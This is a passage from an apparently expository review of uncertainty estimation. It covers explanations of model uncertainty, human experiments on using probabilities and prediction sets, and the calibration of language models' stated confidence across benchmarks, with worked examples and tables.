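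CLUE's explanations can also reflect the generative model's weaknesses rather than the prediction model's uncertainty. When Antorán and colleagues used a generative model that was too simple, reconstructing a digit alone made it look less ambiguous, and the explanations highlighted strokes that the generative model couldn't reproduce.

An uncertain input can usually be changed in more than one way to make the model certain. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, show a digit that small changes could turn into a clear 7 or a clear 9. Their method searches for several different explanations because many of those found by restarting CLUE are nearly the same. But no collection of counterfactuals can show whether the writer meant a 7 or a 9. Antorán and colleagues stress that the changes also have no causal meaning.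 If a model would be more certain about a patient with lower blood pressure, lowering this patient's blood pressure wouldn't necessarily make the diagnosis clearer.

### How good are the explanations?

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, took four properties from research on explaining predictions and added a fifth, conveyance:

- **Correctness:** replacing the features with the largest attributions should reduce the uncertainty.
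- **Consistency:** repeating the calculation with different random seeds should give similar attributions.
- **Continuity:** a slight change to the input that leaves the uncertainty about the same should hardly change the attributions.
- **Compactness:** a few features should account for most of the uncertainty.
- **Conveyance:** uncertainty from a known source should show up in the attributions.

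They test conveyance in two ways. The first test raises a single feature to four standard deviations above its average, which should make it a more important source of uncertainty. The score, relative rank improvement, is (old rank − new rank)/old rank, so a feature that moves from sixth place to second scores 0.67. The second test, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the attributions with an approximate formula for how random changes inside the network carry through to the explanation.

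The ensembles were created with dropout or DropConnect and combined with several attribution methods. The table shows all eight metrics for the dropout ensembles on wine-quality data. The three "tracing methods" follow a prediction back through the network, while SHAP and LIME change the inputs at random and measure the effect.

| Metric | Better if | Tracing methods | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
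| Correctness | lower | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Consistency, cosine similarity | higher | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Consistency, rank correlation | higher | 0.96–0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Continuity | lower | 24–26 | 4.5 | 510 |
| Compactness | lower | 1.70–1.72 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Conveyance, rank improvement | higher | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance, cosine similarity | higher | 0.71–0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
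| Conveyance, rank correlation | higher | 0.69–0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly, because the covariance method doesn't strictly allow explanations that involve random sampling. They included the two partly to test whether the metrics would score them poorly. Most did, but the continuity metric ranked SHAP best.

A possible reason is that SHAP divides the uncertainty almost equally among the features. Its compactness score is 2.38, and the highest possible score with 11 features is 2.40, which occurs when all attributions are equal. An explanation that always divides the uncertainty almost equally is very stable but gives the user almost no information. This would also explain how SHAP can have a cosine similarity of 0.96 between repeated runs while the order of the features is essentially random.

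The two conveyance tests disagree as well. Across individual wines, the correlation between rank improvement and either version of the similarity score was between −0.11 and 0.09. On handwritten digits, most methods scored close to 1 on the rank version of the similarity score when the ensemble came from DropConnect, yet rank improvement was negative for every method. (The scale of this metric is lopsided, because a fall from first place to third scores −2 and no rise can score more than 1. Shuffling the 11 wine features at random would give an average of about −0.65, so SHAP's −0.50 is close to chance.)

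Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two tests capture different aspects of conveyance. I think the difference is more basic, because the similarity score checks attributions against how the model works, while rank improvement checks them against the expectation that an extreme value should make the model less certain. If the model's uncertainty doesn't respond to the extreme value, an accurate explanation will score poorly on rank improvement.

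### A test with doctors

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose an estimate that comes with its own explanation. Their network compresses a patient's record to make a prediction, and an extra component tries to rebuild the record from the compressed version. The uncertainty is

sum over features of (error in rebuilding the feature) × (importance of the feature for the prediction).

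Each term is that feature's attribution, so the attributions add up to the uncertainty by construction. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist said that a yes-or-no entry was insufficient and that one would have to know how much the man smoked.

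The method was best or tied for best at separating wrong predictions from right ones on four medical datasets (AUROC 0.79 to 0.93), but it mainly measures how unfamiliar a record is. In the running example, a typical patient in group B has a 50% risk of illness. If the network can rebuild that patient's record well, the reported uncertainty will be low, even though nobody could predict the outcome.

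Wang and colleagues then showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and uncertainty score. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts rated how much they agreed with each prediction, then saw which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty and reported whether this had changed their confidence.

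Before seeing any explanation, the experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise their confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and the experts' confidence rose in 4 of 15 responses. In all four, the experts wrote that the explanation matched what they were unsure about themselves.

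The study can't establish much with five people and nine images. It also included no correct predictions with high uncertainty, so it can't show whether explanations also make experts doubt correct predictions, a drawback one would expect from drawing attention to possible problems.

### Can an explanation be faithful if the uncertainty is wrong?

An explanation can be faithful, in the sense that it accurately describes the model, even when the model is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this distinction for language models. It calls a model's expression of uncertainty faithful if the expression matches the model's internal state, and describes errors made with genuine confidence as "honest mistakes". The same distinction applies to attributions. For the ten networks that agree on a melting point of 150°C, the covariance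 method would divide a variance of 4 among the molecule's features. That division could be accurate and still not reveal that the prediction is 30°C too low.

Attribution methods can also assign uncertainty only to features that the model receives. If the patients' records don't mention smoking, no method will attribute any uncertainty to it.

A faithful explanation of a wrong estimate helps a developer locate the fault. If a feature's attribution doesn't rise when its value is extreme, the developer can check whether the total uncertainty rose. If it did, the explanation may have missed the source, and if it didn't, the uncertainty estimate itself needs work. A doctor with one patient can't run such checks, and may find the explanation convincing for the same reason as the experts in those four responses.

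We can find out whether an explanation is right about the world only by acting on it and checking the results. Bley and colleagues used attributions to decide how to improve a training set, and the retrained model was more accurate. The oncologist's remark about the smoker is also a hypothesis that needs testing, because the 0.48 shows only that the network poorly reconstructed an entry that mattered for its prediction. A hospital could test it by recording how much its patients smoke, retraining the model with that data, and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes about smokers.

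## Do people make better decisions when they are shown uncertainty?

People may misread or ignore an uncertainty estimate even when it refers to something definite and comes with an accurate explanation. Only experiments with people can show whether they do. To find out what the uncertainty estimates add, researchers have to compare people who see them alongside a model's answers with people who see the same answers alone. If they only compared people with and without the model's help, any improvement might be due to the answers rather than the uncertainty estimates.

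### What does "a 30% chance of rain" mean?

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. They could choose between rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, and rain in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first, which matches the definition of calibration. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time" and most often rated the correct reading as the least appropriate. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to get it right (a correlation of 0.2). In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan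 Joslyn describes people making the same mistakes with a 20% chance of rain, taking it to mean 20% of the time or 20% of the region.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misunderstand the forecast because it doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of (the reference class), so people fill this in themselves. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

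The misreadings of the rain forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. For an hour's errand on foot, people with the correct reading said they would take an umbrella if the forecast chance of rain was at least 56% on average, compared with 54% for those with the "time" reading and 51% for those with the "region" reading. All three readings imply a broadly similar chance of getting wet on a short walk. But a farmer who needs some rain tomorrow would be misled by the "time" reading into thinking that rain was certain.

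Words are less precise than numbers, but they can convey information that a number leaves out. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and "chance" and "probability" for randomness. It argues that people who can see both a model's reasons and its uncertainty will quickly learn when to trust it, but it offers no experiment to support this. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

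### What people think a language model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users can tell how uncertain a language model is. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. The 301 participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

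When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities separated the two better (0.75 to 0.78), so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence rose with the certainty the models expressed, as it should. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

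Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system with matched wording by selecting, after the experiment, only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. With these responses, people's beliefs were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers better than with the ordinary explanations. However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to people who have no better answer and no way to find one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%.

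Two studies from 2026 suggest that adding an explanation doesn't solve the problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Their confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 on a 7-point scale when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

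In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They had been told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Someone who believed this and found the questions this hard should have adopted nearly every answer. If the AI was as accurate on these questions, adopting all its answers would have raised participants' accuracy by about 26 percentage points over the 49.8% they achieved.

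### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) offers an explanation. People usually combine the model's prediction with an opinion of their own, and a sensible person will do this with a monotone rule. If a doctor would treat a patient given her own level of suspicion and the model's reported risk, she would also treat the patient if either were higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that even with a perfectly calibrated model, every monotone rule can be worse than the best possible rule.

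We can add numbers to a small example from their proof. Suppose a doctor sees 600 patients, 100 in each of the six combinations below. The table shows how many of each 100 are ill.

| Doctor's own suspicion | Model reports 40% | Model reports 50% | Model reports 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The model is calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 patients with a reported risk of 40% are ill. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since 20% of patients are ill when her suspicion is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high. But among patients with a reported risk of 50%, those for whom her suspicion is high are much less likely to be ill than those for whom it is medium. This could happen if an old scar raised both the doctor's suspicion and the model's estimate without raising the risk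 of illness.

Suppose that treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing an ill one, so the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 50%. The number of mistakes depends on how she combines the two sources:

- 240 if she uses only her own suspicion, or only the model;
- 180 with the best monotone rule, which treats everyone with high suspicion and also those with medium suspicion and a reported risk of 50%;
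- 120 with the best possible rule, which treats only the three groups in which 80 of 100 are ill.

To follow the best possible rule when the model reports 50%, the doctor would have to treat the patients she is moderately worried about and send home the ones she is very worried about. She is unlikely to discover this rule and would have good reason to distrust it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence aligned with a person's if the event is at least as frequent whenever one confidence is higher and the other is no lower. With perfect alignment, some monotone decision rule is optimal. A developer can achieve alignment by recalibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would then report either 20% or 80% for every patient, and the doctor could simply follow it. This recalibration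 would require her to record her suspicion before seeing the model's number.

They also reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photo or detecting sarcasm. On average, people became more confident when the model's confidence was higher, as the theory assumes. People with the model's advice did better than the model alone only on the city task, where people's confidence and the model's were best aligned. This is weak evidence that alignment helps, because the four tasks also differ in many other ways.

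*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the model's probability of red and could change their guess. The model was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied how well its probabilities aligned with participants' own confidence by choosing which cards to show. In the worst-aligned group, the cards shown tended to include too few reds when the pile had more red than the model's probability implied, and too many when it had less.

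When a participant's first guess wasn't the best one, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. However, one of the better-aligned groups saw an unbiased sample of cards, and the other saw cards biased in the opposite direction from the worst-aligned group's. The cards were therefore misleading in different rounds for each group, so part of the difference may come from the cards and not from alignment.

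A fourth group provides a cleaner test. It saw the same kind of misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the model for different levels of the participants' confidence. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, and raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. Alignment probably matters, but the benefit of improving it in this way has been small so far. (The researchers expect a larger effect from finer recalibration with more data.)

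### Can people learn to correct a model's confidence?

Someone who uses a model every day may learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people learn this kind of correction, with 200 participants who each completed 50 rounds. In every round, participants watched moving coloured dots and saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful information.

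The AI was right half the time for every group, but each group saw its confidence distorted in a different way. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Stated confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low, and eventually did as well as those who saw undistorted confidence. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. This supports the assumption that people use monotone rules and find it hard to abandon them.

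These were easy conditions for learning. Feedback was immediate, and the confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. A doctor who uses a model with much less informative confidence, and who learns the outcome months later, would take far longer to discover that the confidence is distorted.

A miscalibrated display can be the best for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw the output of a network that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without help. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the network's answers.

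Calibration improved only in the first group, whose average calibration score (the calibration part of the Brier score) fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The other groups' scores hardly changed. When participants in the first group gave a probability of 90%, the true frequency was roughly two-thirds at the start and about three-quarters by the end. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them, so people mainly learned from the cautious display to give less extreme probabilities.

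Calibrated probabilities from a 94% accurate network are mostly close to 0% or 100%, so they give a novice little information beyond the answer itself. Novices who are right about 70% of the time need to learn to be much less certain than the network. However, the experiment concerns what people learn for later, so it doesn't show that cautious probabilities improve decisions while the network is still available.

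### Do prediction sets help?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set and told participants what it was. Only the conformal sets varied in size, so only they indicated how uncertain the model was about each case.

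On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three fixed answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had no help was 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. Conformal sets didn't consistently save time.

The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets averaging 2.5 answers, 56.9% with less efficient ones averaging 2.8, and 55.4% with sets fixed at three. But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always choosing it. The model alone was also more accurate on the name task. On the photo task, people with conformal sets were more accurate than the model overall, but for kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

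*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found a less favourable result with 600 people. Each participant labelled 16 ImageNet photos, of which 12 were heavily corrupted. Participants had either no help or one of three displays: the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. On ordinary photos, people with conformal sets did no better than those with the other two displays, and sometimes did worse. On corrupted photos, the sets had some advantage, especially when small.

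Much of the difference between the two trials probably comes from what the prediction sets were compared with. The first trial compared them with three fixed answers that had no measure of uncertainty. The second compared them with displays that included probabilities, which were well calibrated on ordinary photos but not on corrupted ones, while the sets kept good coverage on both. The second trial also had many more possible labels, and even for ordinary photos, about one set in 20 contained more than 100. Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them, since they were willing to pay roughly the same for each.

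The earlier theory of prediction sets assumed a cautious user who picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. People who have to name one object can't use a set this way and must choose from it using their own judgement. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe several strategies people might follow and call the relationship between coverage guarantees and users' goals "murky". For example, a 95% coverage guarantee doesn't give the probability of each answer in the set.

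Another approach is to let people choose only from the set. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. An AI system narrowed down the available actions, and the player had to choose from those that remained. Players with this system did about 30% better than players on their own, and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier image-labelling experiment in which people tended to be more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could ignore it.

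### Does the user have to understand the estimate?

An estimate that people are free to ignore can improve their decisions only if they respond to it in roughly the right way. This doesn't always require knowing what the number means. Most of the Europeans with umbrellas misread the forecast but would still have used it sensibly. The people who corrected an overconfident AI learned to do so from feedback, without being told how accurate it was. In the wildfire game, the system had already restricted the choices, so players didn't have to interpret any uncertainty.

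People need to understand what an uncertainty estimate means when they can't learn from feedback and a misreading would change their decision. A patient who has to decide once whether to take Prozac can't learn what "30–50%" means by trial and error. For such decisions, a developer should state the reference class next to the number ("of 100 patients with results like yours, about 30 have the disease") and test whether users can explain what it means. Even then, understanding the estimate isn't enough to ensure a better decision. Participants in the language-model study could recognise doubtful answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, but they had no better answers to replace them with.

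When software acts on an uncertainty estimate, its users don't have to understand the estimate, but the engineer who writes the rule does, as does anyone who later has to check whether the rule works on new data. A mail sorter that passes every envelope with two possible zip codes to a clerk works equally well whether or not the clerk knows what coverage means. But if an engineer programs a machine to stop whenever an ensemble's standard deviation exceeds 5%, mistaking the standard deviation for the chance of an error, that mistake affects every decision the machine makes.

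## Do language models' confidence statements meet the criteria?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This doesn't produce a confidence value for the whole answer, so a developer has to decide where to get one. There are four main sources, and they can give very different values for the same answer.

### Where a confidence value comes from

**Token probabilities.** Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have separate probabilities. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the word "true" as the confidence. Companies that sell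 access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities.

**Agreement across samples.** The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and groups the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 70%. As with an ensemble's predictions, the answers can agree and still be wrong. In *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this method used about 9,500 tokens per maths question to produce a confidence value. A model trained to state its confidence after a single answer used about 840, and one trained to state it before answering used 10. None of the three was consistently best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

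A **probe** is a small model that uses the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers.

**Verbalized confidence.** The developer simply asks the model how sure it is, which works with any model.

Token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence in some tests and worse in others. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two in five small models on a difficult exam with ten options per question. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points too high on average. Token probabilities were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 to 0.50, against 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence. On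 easier tests, neither source was consistently better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested three other small models on maths problems and found that token probabilities were much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.68 to 0.75, against 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence.

### Is stated confidence calibrated?

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence with 200 unpublished four-option questions. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave the probability that each answer was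 right.

Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

The paper treats a low Brier score as good calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy. A calibrated model that is right between 25% and 75% of the time and always states its accuracy as its confidence scores worse than the guesser's 0.1875, so a score above 0.1875 is not by itself evidence of miscalibration. Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster's expected score cannot exceed 0.25.

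Accuracy also doesn't show how good the volunteer's confidence was. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so always stating 82.7% confidence would have scored 0.143. Varying its confidence from question to question improved this by 0.040. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, so a constant forecast would have scored 0.208, but varying the confidence improved this by 0.103, more than twice the model's improvement. The improvement equals informativeness minus miscalibration.

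The ranking also depends on how the researchers scored refusals. When a model declined to answer, they counted it as a random guess at 25% confidence. Most refusals didn't indicate uncertainty, because they came from OpenAI and older Gemini models that wouldn't reproduce words from copyrighted books.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, in which stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. These averages combine opposite errors, since most models were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and it arises whenever confidence only partly tracks difficulty. For example, a model whose stated confidence is 85% on every test is 25 points overconfident on a test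 where it gets 60% right and 10 points underconfident where it gets 95% right.

To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess how long an American of a given age and sex would live, and to state the probability that the guess would be close enough. Official life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. Across all versions of the task, models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

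A model's calibration therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a figure from one test may not hold on another test or for a successor model. Flash-Lite was among Google's newest models when it came last on ConfidenceBench, behind models from the previous generation.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested six newer models as agents that could search files and run programs by themselves. The models answered 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each. In one condition they received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to find these among many irrelevant ones. The table shows the most common levels of stated confidence for the two models with the greatest contrast.

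| Model | Documents | Confidence range | Answers | Average stated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | relevant only | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | all | 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | relevant only | 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | relevant only | 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Fable 5 | all | 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Fable 5 | all | 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |

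OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence for every answer in the first condition, so a user couldn't tell which ones to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was nearly calibrated at the top of the scale. Its 80–89% confidence ratings were a useful warning, although answers in that range were correct much less often than 80–89% of the time.

These results are less reliable than the exact percentages make them look. The study comes from a single researcher at a company, and its 123 answers are not independent because they cover only 41 questions. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes models look more overconfident than they are. In the harder condition, 72% of the answers it marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%.

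People who use an agent may want to know its chance of success before paying for an attempt. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three open-weight models descriptions of computer tasks, such as repairing a code repository, and asked how likely they were to succeed. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on average, and two small models by 22 and 38. On the harder one, the figures were 15, 24 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

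On the easier benchmark, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts, so stating 72.8% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.20 or better. The same method would have given the small models scores of 0.25 or better. All three models would therefore have scored better by stating their average success rate for every task, regardless of its description, had that rate been available to them.

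### What happens when the wording or the answer changes?

A language model's user can ask the same question in many ways and get the same answer in many forms. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that the usual measures ignore this. They begin with a simulation of 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Every question has a difficulty d, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with probability 1 − d. They then compare four ways of assigning confidence:

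| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − d, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The estimator in the second row does not use the answer, yet it is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. It scores well because it assigns high confidence to easy questions, which account for most of the right answers.

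Such an estimator shows perfectly which questions a user should send to an expert, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. But it is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, because it gives both the same confidence.

Their three tests check how confidence responds to changes in language. None requires knowing the correct answer.

- **Robustness:** reword the instructions in ten ways, keep the cases where the answer has the same meaning, and calculate the standard deviation of the confidence. The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
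- **Stability:** sample ten answers to one prompt, take the largest group with the same meaning, and calculate the score in the same way.
- **Sensitivity:** take the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest group, and subtract the average difference within the largest group. The score is the average size of the result.

Suppose eight answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Canberra", each with a confidence of 0.9, and two are "Sydney", each with a confidence of 0.6. The stability score is then 1 and the sensitivity score is 0.3.

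Xia and colleagues applied the tests to 10 methods and 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four sets of factual questions. The table shows averages across the models for two of the sets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure).

| Source of confidence | ECE, SciQ / PopQA | AUROC, SciQ / PopQA | Sensitivity, SciQ / PopQA |
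|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| Boosted token probability | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
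| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the answer too | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Score from attention patterns | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Score from hidden states | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

On these two sets, every method scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on robustness and between 0.92 and 1 on stability, but low on sensitivity. Like the second estimator in the simulation, the probe that reads only the question had good calibration, fairly good AUROC and no sensitivity. It ranked best when the researchers combined all six measures. Larger models did slightly better on the new tests, but not consistently.

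Low sensitivity is not always a fault, however. Platt scaling left the AUROC of token probabilities unchanged, yet it reduced their sensitivity by more than three-quarters. It did so by moving the values closer together, which can be exactly what an overconfident model needs. The measure also ignores direction. In the example, confidence of 0.6 in Canberra and 0.9 in Sydney would again give 0.3. And if a model gives two different wrong answers, an ideal estimator assigns both a confidence of zero and gets no credit for sensitivity. (The ideal estimator escapes this in the simulation because all wrong answers to a question count as having the same meaning.)

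Xia and colleagues didn't test agreement across samples, because their measures also need several samples. They point out that this method would give the same confidence to two contradictory answers that appeared equally often.

High robustness scores also depend on the model stating a confidence that can be compared. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that with one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the examples in a film-review sentiment test. With most other wordings, it usually gave one. A program that used these numbers to decide which answers to check would fail after a seemingly harmless change to the prompt.

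### Do probes work on new tasks?

A probe learns from one collection of questions, and the relation between activations and correctness may be different elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained probes on maths problems and then used them on programming tasks and factual questions, for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

| Model size | ECE, maths | ECE, programming | ECE, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
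| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
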